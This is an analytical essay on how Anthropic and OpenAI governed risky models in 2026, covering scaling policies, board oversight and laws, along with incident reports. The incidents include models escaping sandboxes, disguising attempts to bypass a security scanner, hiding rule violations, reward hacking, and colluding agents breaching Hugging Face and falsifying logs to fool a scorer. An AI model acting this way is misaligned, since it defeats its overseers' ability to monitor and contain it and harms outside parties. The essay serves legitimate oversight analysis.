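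Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer base their decision on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report describes how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found and which protections are in place, and it must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then approve it, and only afterward share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

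The board and the Trust must approve a report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. This requirement is a better safeguard than the one in OpenAI's rival-release clause, because people outside management have to accept the argument before Anthropic can act on it. But it applies only if Anthropic acknowledges relying on the argument.

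Risk Reports do not coincide with launches. If, between reports, Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. Employees may therefore use a model for weeks before the public reads about its risks.

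The RSP gives staff more rights than departing OpenAI employees had in 2024. They can report violations anonymously, and complaints about the officer go to at least one director. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Until 8 July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the full Risk Reports. A revision that took effect that day guaranteed at least 200 employees full access and gave the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

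### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause training and release if its safeguards could not keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed this commitment and divided the old requirements into two groups. Anthropic would still meet some regardless of what its competitors did, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Others, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry.

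In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded governments or other companies to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also made the familiar argument that less careful rivals could take the lead.

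Critics disliked both the decision and the precedent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised the change as Anthropic no longer promising to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argued that Anthropic could have shown governments that the danger was serious far more convincingly by pausing than with a report. They added that if the real obstacle was a lack of collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

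The promise had been weaker than many people believed. From October 2024 the policy had included a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely and ended up fairly sympathetic to the revision, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also recounted Anthropic's argument that the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean an expensive pause. This argument is persuasive and applies equally to OpenAI's rule about halting development of Critical models.

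However, Anthropic could have removed the automatic pause without leaving so much to its managers. Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability, which would have added little burden. Anthropic kept a duty to delay models able to replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, but only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026, list of revisions). This helps an executive who already wants to pause, but it doesn't give employees a commitment they can hold the company to.

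The revision also dropped the policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and guessed that Anthropic considered such risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. So when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months later because of the model's hacking ability, no cybersecurity threshold in the policy required it to.

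### The Trust before and after the share listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. Anthropic designed it with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of shares with the power to elect and remove a growing number of directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. Later that month Anthropic allowed the Trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto reviewers.

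Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares on the Nasdaq. The filing lists five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a single share of another class (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so new investors cannot outvote them as long as they stay united.

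The Trust still chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors and the founders choose three, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. But if the Trust nominates someone for one of its four seats in particular, or removes that seat's occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. If employees side against the Trust, it can count on filling only three seats, one short of a majority.

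Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that it would gain real control only once enough founders had left. He also thought the Trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In October it had one empty seat and four members: Neil Shah, a global health specialist, who chaired it; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

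Because employees hold shares, they may use their vote to resist trustees who want to slow the company down, but they could also use it to protect a cautious director from removal. The listing shields Anthropic's board from shareholders better than it shields the Trust from the founders, though investors without enough votes to replace the directors can still sell their shares. The new pressure to deliver profits will test Anthropic's commitment to humanity's benefit, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the filing left the company "wiggle room".

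### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The other large developers have similar frameworks. Anthropic says Google DeepMind adopted one within months of Anthropic's first. OpenAI drew on Meta's when it chose which abilities to track. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all published versions in 2025. Google DeepMind left approval of a release to its corporate governance bodies. Meta said it would not release a model it rated high-risk and would stop developing one it rated critical, and it left the rating to senior managers. Microsoft gave the release decision to its executive officers or their delegates.

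### What the law adds

These policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires something like them, and so does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the EU's AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both.

OpenAI must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, report on the risks of each model the rules cover, and notify the authorities of certain serious incidents by set deadlines. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund. For models the EU rules cover, OpenAI must update its report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. OpenAI names a serious incident as one possible cause. It also considers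 every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

The legal framework counts much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It is looser in other ways. It mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight. It also doesn't require development to halt when a model becomes Critical.

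Not For Private Gain argued that this matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the legal framework, but not for breaking the stricter promises in the older document. OpenAI (2026) had already said, when it published the new framework, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic similarly handles its legal duties in a separate document and describes the RSP as voluntary. So the law makes it harder for a company to abandon its published procedure, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's description of its duties includes no requirement to get an official's permission before a launch.

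### Independence, triggers and judgement

The people who know the most about a model tend to be the least independent. The chief executive appoints the SAG's members, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee. The SSC is more independent of management, but every member except Kolter also sits on the company's board. All the SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that they had their own staff. OpenAI had also not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, who was due by late October. The SSC can stop a launch if it knows there is a problem, but it depends on management to tell it.

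The Trust's members have no money at stake, but they do not vote on ordinary releases. They can commission a review or replace directors, though either would probably take longer than a launch.

After an incident at OpenAI, response teams working under the legal framework contain the problem, look for its cause and determine whether the company must report it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must re-examine its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, and the SAG can fast-track urgent cases. Neither document requires the company to suspend training or postpone a release in the meantime. Under Anthropic's RSP, extra risk analyses depend on a model's abilities, so an escape from a test would not by itself require a new analysis.

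Both procedures also treat a capability evaluation mainly as a source of evidence, although the test itself can be dangerous. For a High model, OpenAI must have misuse safeguards ready before outsiders get access, and misalignment safeguards ready before large-scale internal use. Evaluators may test the model before either set of safeguards is ready, with only the sandbox and other general security to contain it.

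The most important terms have no fixed meaning. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and the SAG uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, treating test scores as only part of the evidence. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a fixed test can become outdated within months. As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it had become difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, and published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

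## January to July 2026: models held back before the summer's breaches came to light

Before the breaches became public in July, several OpenAI and Anthropic models had already proved difficult to handle under these procedures. OpenAI released one after deciding that a disputed safeguard did not apply to it, and later cut off its own employees' access to another. Anthropic withheld its strongest model from general release and interrupted its training work, without citing a rule that required either step. The written policies were a poor guide to which models the companies would hold back, or for how long.

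### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the launch safety report, shows that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. It completed 80% of the attack scenarios in simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not consider these results proof of High ability, and the model solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI still applied its High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that ability.

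OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required customers who often used the riskier hacking functions to verify their identity. Testers trying to defeat the monitor found six methods that worked on every test example. OpenAI decided these flaws should not block the launch, since it had other protections and could fix the flaws afterwards. The SAG found the safeguards sufficient.

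The dispute concerned a different requirement, for safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without them and so had broken California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Under that law, breaking its own published framework can cost a developer millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only when a model had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

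Both sides could cite the Preparedness Framework. Its entry for High cybersecurity lists misalignment safeguards as a requirement for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the harm to be prevented. The concern is that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitors, and also to act alone for long periods, could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. If the safeguards exist to prevent that harm, it makes sense to require them only for models that could cause it, but the requirement as written has no such limit.

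OpenAI acknowledged its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". A commentary from before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had concluded that High cybersecurity ability would "probably" trigger the safeguards for large-scale internal use. That is closer to the critics' reading, though "probably" suggests the text was unclear even to someone with no stake in this launch.

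OpenAI's case that the model lacked autonomy was weaker. The company admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its experts, including the SAG. In the same document, it described the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers had also seen the model keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

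OpenAI therefore assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model did not have enough autonomy to matter even though it could not measure autonomy properly. The assumption about autonomy spared OpenAI a requirement that it was probably not ready to meet. When monitoring internal use, OpenAI reviewed the model's actions only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

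The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. This argument is hard to rebut, because rewriting a sentence would have taken far less time than building the safeguards. Instead, OpenAI used the document announcing the model to explain what it had meant by the rule. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. The separate legal framework that OpenAI adopted in May makes a similar complaint harder to bring. Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned the same safeguards again in July, after the Hugging Face breach.

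### What Anthropic learned from using Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Employees could start using previous models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This model was such a large improvement that the company first held it back for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, security and other fields ran about a dozen sets of checks. They found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and recommended going ahead.

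Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that the review missed the most worrying behaviour. Over the following weeks, staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. During one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then published details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to other employees, despite a warning to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

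Anthropic wrote that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let employees use them. The failures were rare and tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests simulated poorly. A 24-hour check is a small burden, but reviewers are very unlikely to see such failures during it. The company planned to repeat the check for future models, with more preparation and more realistic tests.

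Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, but also probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the expert takes them on harder climbs. Employees gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and supervised it less closely, so a rare mistake could do more damage. The comparison is reasonable, and it implies that a good average score on alignment tests is not enough to justify wider access.

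### Withheld from the public, though the policy allowed a release

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its hacking ability. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. In outside tests, it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than 10 hours, although the simulated networks had weak defences. It failed against a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

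Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes who could use the model instead. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft, would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay. It monitored their use but did not automatically block dangerous requests, because a filter would have stopped some functions that defenders needed.

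By June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These findings are a good argument for giving defenders early access, but the benefit depends on how many of the flaws they repair. Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them would leave attackers a long list of targets.

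In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model under the RSP and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Managers were therefore more cautious than the policy required, which counts against the idea that a company will always do the minimum. But they could also lift the restriction when they saw fit. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that in late May Anthropic was planning to release models of this class to all customers soon, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. The Mythos models themselves stayed restricted for longer, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

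Anthropic lost ordinary sales by withholding the model, but its employees kept using it, so it could help them build its successors.

### A dispute over the deadline for publishing risks

The RSP requires a separate risk analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the day of the announcement. The update rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

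Critics argued that the analysis was late. Anthropic mentioned in its announcement that many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. If giving it to outside companies counted as public deployment, the analysis was due when the first of them received access. Under the other interpretation, a public deployment is one that members of the public can use, so the deadline had not arrived and Anthropic published voluntarily.

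The ordinary meaning of "public" favours the second reading. But Anthropic cited the same rule in the system card when it explained how it had assessed the model, which suggests that it thought the limited release counted, though it may have copied the passage from an earlier system card without considering the implication. If the limited release did count, it is hard to see why access for the first partners would not. They run software on which much of the internet depends, so a misaligned model could do a lot of damage in their hands.

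Critics also cited the 30-day limit for models in internal use, since staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days by 7 April. This complaint is weaker, because the 30 days start only once Anthropic has determined that the added risk is significant, and a risk that is "very low, but higher" may not qualify. However, the policy set no deadline for that determination, so Anthropic could use a model for months without breaking the rule if it had not yet decided whether the added risk was significant.

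### Anthropic's unannounced interruptions

Anthropic had also interrupted its work several times that year. It didn't give a full account of these interruptions until 31 August, a month after disclosing its models' break-ins.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version saved before these habits appeared and changed the training tasks to prevent them from recurring.

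The rollback lost only three days and did not end the problem. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records from across the model's training and found that in about 0.01% of episodes the model had got around network restrictions, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. The company called this "highly concerning". These episodes occurred during training exercises, months before the summer's disclosures.

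By spring, Anthropic was creating RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, faster than it could check them. It had also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real thinking, which would make chain-of-thought monitoring (automated review of the written reasoning) less useful. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairing them.

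The freeze applied to changes in the environments, and Anthropic did not say that training stopped, so it was a smaller sacrifice than a month without training. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. It also suspects that the clean-up may have prevented worse incidents, and its later experiments gave this some support, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the freeze.

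The company-wide security effort that also began in April was probably more expensive. It reassigned about 150 product engineers, and some researchers left training projects to help. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Tying the end of a pause to results is more sensible than setting a date in advance, because it removes the incentive to simply wait for the date. However, Anthropic wrote the criteria itself and did not publish them.

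Anthropic said it acted partly because its staff's use of autonomous agents had outgrown the existing controls. By then, employees had been using Mythos Preview for about six weeks. The company already had some protections, but it began the larger effort only after it had a model worth stealing. It did not attribute the rollback, the freeze or the staff transfers to any requirement in the RSP.

### OpenAI cuts off a long-running model

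On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused employees' access to one of its most persistent research models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose system designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model began to behave in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

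Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around. In one evaluation, its instructions were to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But participants in the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to post their results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the technique and later used it in record-setting entries. This did no harm and may even have been useful, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

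In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its next attempt. It wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner, which would have helped a monitor reading that reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, since a series of individually acceptable steps could lead to something nobody would have approved.

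Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

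That judgement seems generous in at least one case. The model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out before running. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the monitor succeeded, and the post mentions no outside review of the decision to restore access. It says that limited access had resumed "several weeks" earlier, but not when the pause began, how long it lasted or who ordered it, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI lost by pausing.

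The post does not mention the Preparedness Framework either, although the February dispute bears directly on this model. OpenAI had argued then that misalignment safeguards were mandatory when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. The new model was built to work alone for long periods and could also escape a sandbox. If it rated High in cybersecurity, even OpenAI's narrower reading would have required the safeguards before large-scale internal use. Because OpenAI kept the use limited, it did not have to settle whether they were required.

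OpenAI concluded that tests before deployment can never anticipate everything, so a company should start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports this, since its one-day review also missed failures that appeared only when employees used the model. But those failures are a reason to start with a small trial, and Anthropic had gone from the review to widespread internal use. OpenAI's more restricted start looks wiser, even though it did not keep the model's results off a public website.

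In a post, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards during its employees' use of the model since access had resumed. Before the post appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation that the company's monitors did not cover.

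## July 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the warnings OpenAI missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of several models at once. It had launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model, each with its own problem), which were supposed to work alone and offline. Hundreds of them left their isolated environment, cooperated without permission and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them pass the test. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research prototype, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

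### The signs between May and July

On 26 May, during training, agents first reached the internet from an environment that should not have allowed it. At about the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access, but training continued. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told.

OpenAI's agents had also misused other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into the company's platform. In separate research that allowed some internet access, they found strangers' login details exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

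On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision.

By then the agents had taken control of an internal software service that many test environments shared. On 4 July they crashed it by overloading it. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found unauthorised accounts and other signs of a takeover. They treated the problem as an outage caused by a security flaw. They fixed the known vulnerability, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board, though the leaders in charge of the response did not know it existed. Cybersecurity tests resumed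 on 7 July, and within about a day agents had regained internet access.

OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack and, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system had attacked it, but it could not identify the model. According to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, its investigators had first tried commercial AI models, but safeguards blocked the forensic work, so they switched to a Chinese model they could run themselves. OpenAI had turned off similar safeguards for the attacking models.

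OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, activity against OpenAI's own systems set off another alert. Agents then gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters before staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Some of that day's activity came from a second unreleased model, a relative of Astra that had been trained differently. On 20 July OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, which led Anthropic to review its own tests.

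The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. A team had seen the behaviour at the start, a security tool flagged it after 32 days, and the outage exposed it again after 40, but the company took much longer to understand the behaviour than to notice it. OpenAI reported no alert about the attack on Hugging Face itself. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had been brought in, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

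### Monitoring, escalation and the power to stop

Before the breach, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. So the models with the fewest restrictions lacked the supervision most likely to reveal what they were doing. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was baffled that frontier labs did not examine such records, and called doing so "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

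OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but this is probably optimistic. The company used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so it was testing itself on a case it already knew. A page is also useful only if somebody acts on it. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and the responders let the test continue.

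The records a monitor would have read may also have been unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments by agents trying to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the records. But the agents seemed to make no effort to disguise their written reasoning, which was often frank, so a monitor would still have had plenty of evidence.

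OpenAI also acknowledged failures in how staff passed on and acted on the early signs. By 5 July the team from May and the responders from June had each seen part of the pattern, but the leaders handling the outage did not grasp its significance. The company's explanation, which is plausible, is that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who sees a model cheat in training is looking at a familiar nuisance, and a security engineer who finds a compromised server will want to repair it. Apparently nobody was responsible for connecting the two kinds of observation.

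OpenAI was less definite about whether staff should have acted sooner. It wrote in a blog post on 26 August that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in a technical report published the same day it wrote "could have". It was still reviewing how staff had handled the signals and did not say who had made which decision.

OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, an admission that the old rules had left room for doubt. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity. Making stopping the default would have helped the on-call staff in June, who had to judge an unfamiliar kind of event on a weekend and could easily have felt that they had to justify stopping the test rather than continuing it.

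The authority to halt a model is of limited use if staff can't find and stop its runs quickly. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on the prototype and closely related models. It ended all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, as it began the wider training pause, but on 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family. The shutdown took more than a week even with the whole company mobilised and executives receiving regular reports. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt test runs across the company.

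OpenAI's chronology of events before the disclosure does not mention the bodies that normally rule on a model's safety. In June, the staff on call decided to carry on. Much of the formal procedure concerns releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. The Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review after the disclosure, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

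### The emails about monitoring

In late September, The New York Times reported that employees had warned OpenAI about this weakness. The Straits Times also ran the story, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

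These emails are the strongest evidence that the schedule crowded out safety work. The reporters saw them, and OpenAI had since admitted to the gap they described. The company did not mention them in either of its August accounts. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) concluded that the board should replace OpenAI's management, and predicted that the Times story's headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued the company over harm its agents had caused.

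If the emails mean that executives were rushing tests to meet launch dates, that would help explain why nobody had extended the monitors to cover those tests. Launch pressure is a weaker explanation for what happened on 27 June, because the prototype had no launch date and OpenAI has never suggested that the on-call staff were thinking about one. The staff may just have misjudged the danger. It is also unclear whether the executives' reply concerned ExploitGym or testing in general.

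Employees and outside researchers told the Times that the exchange was typical. 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports that independent researchers had found ways to read OpenAI employees' messages, the company's source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI was at first dismissive of their reports. Staff said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. When reporters asked Brockman about the breach in July, he avoided their questions, saying the company was still investigating.

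Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting them and acts promptly when researchers find flaws. He also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster. None of this contradicts the account of the emails, because a company can have channels for reporting concerns and still overrule the people who use them.

Within days of the disclosure, other staff had described earlier warnings. Reuters reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions, and that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. An anonymous employee told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* brought these reports together and judged that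 OpenAI had apparently ignored the signs, though the employee's remark suggests that staff did respond but treated each escape as a flaw to fix, as they did on 5 July.

A week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. This shows that the company still felt commercial pressure to move quickly after the breach, but it does little to explain why staff missed the signs in May and June.

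### Training faults and unforeseen flaws

OpenAI's own explanation focuses more on how it had trained the prototype, because training had rewarded the model for cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent took control of its machine to complete a step that its tools did not allow. Rewarding these attempts reinforced them, and over one training run the model probed its surroundings more and more often. OpenAI had also taught its models to work in teams, and it believes that some of them did so when they should have been working alone.

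The company called the breach the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a very persistent model and agents that led one another astray. It said it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. There is no reason to doubt that the flaws were new, but OpenAI had good reason to expect an escape of some kind, because its long-running research model had already spent an hour finding a way out of a sandbox to publish its results. Toner (2026), the former director, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent one.

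If nobody knows how to prevent escapes, OpenAI deserves some sympathy for the sandbox's failure, but there is also more reason to watch agents closely and stop them early. Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, said that letting the agent reach a live system was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

The training faults and the missed warnings are also related. In late May the team saw the message board and the internet access during training, while the model could still learn from them. The agents that rebuilt the board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. If the company had stopped in May to investigate, it might have produced a better-behaved model as well as a safer test. It discovered the rise in cheating only when it reviewed old records after the breach.

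### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist agreed to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them question nine of its researchers, but it could remove any non-public information from what they published. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they noted, which included background on how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype.

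They agreed with OpenAI that the agents had cheated because they were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that models cannot solve 30 to 40% of its problems in the intended way, and some agents had budgets large enough to work for days.

The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described agents trying to look up solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI acknowledged this too, and added that its version of the scorer never checked for cheating. The attack could not have improved the agents' results. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

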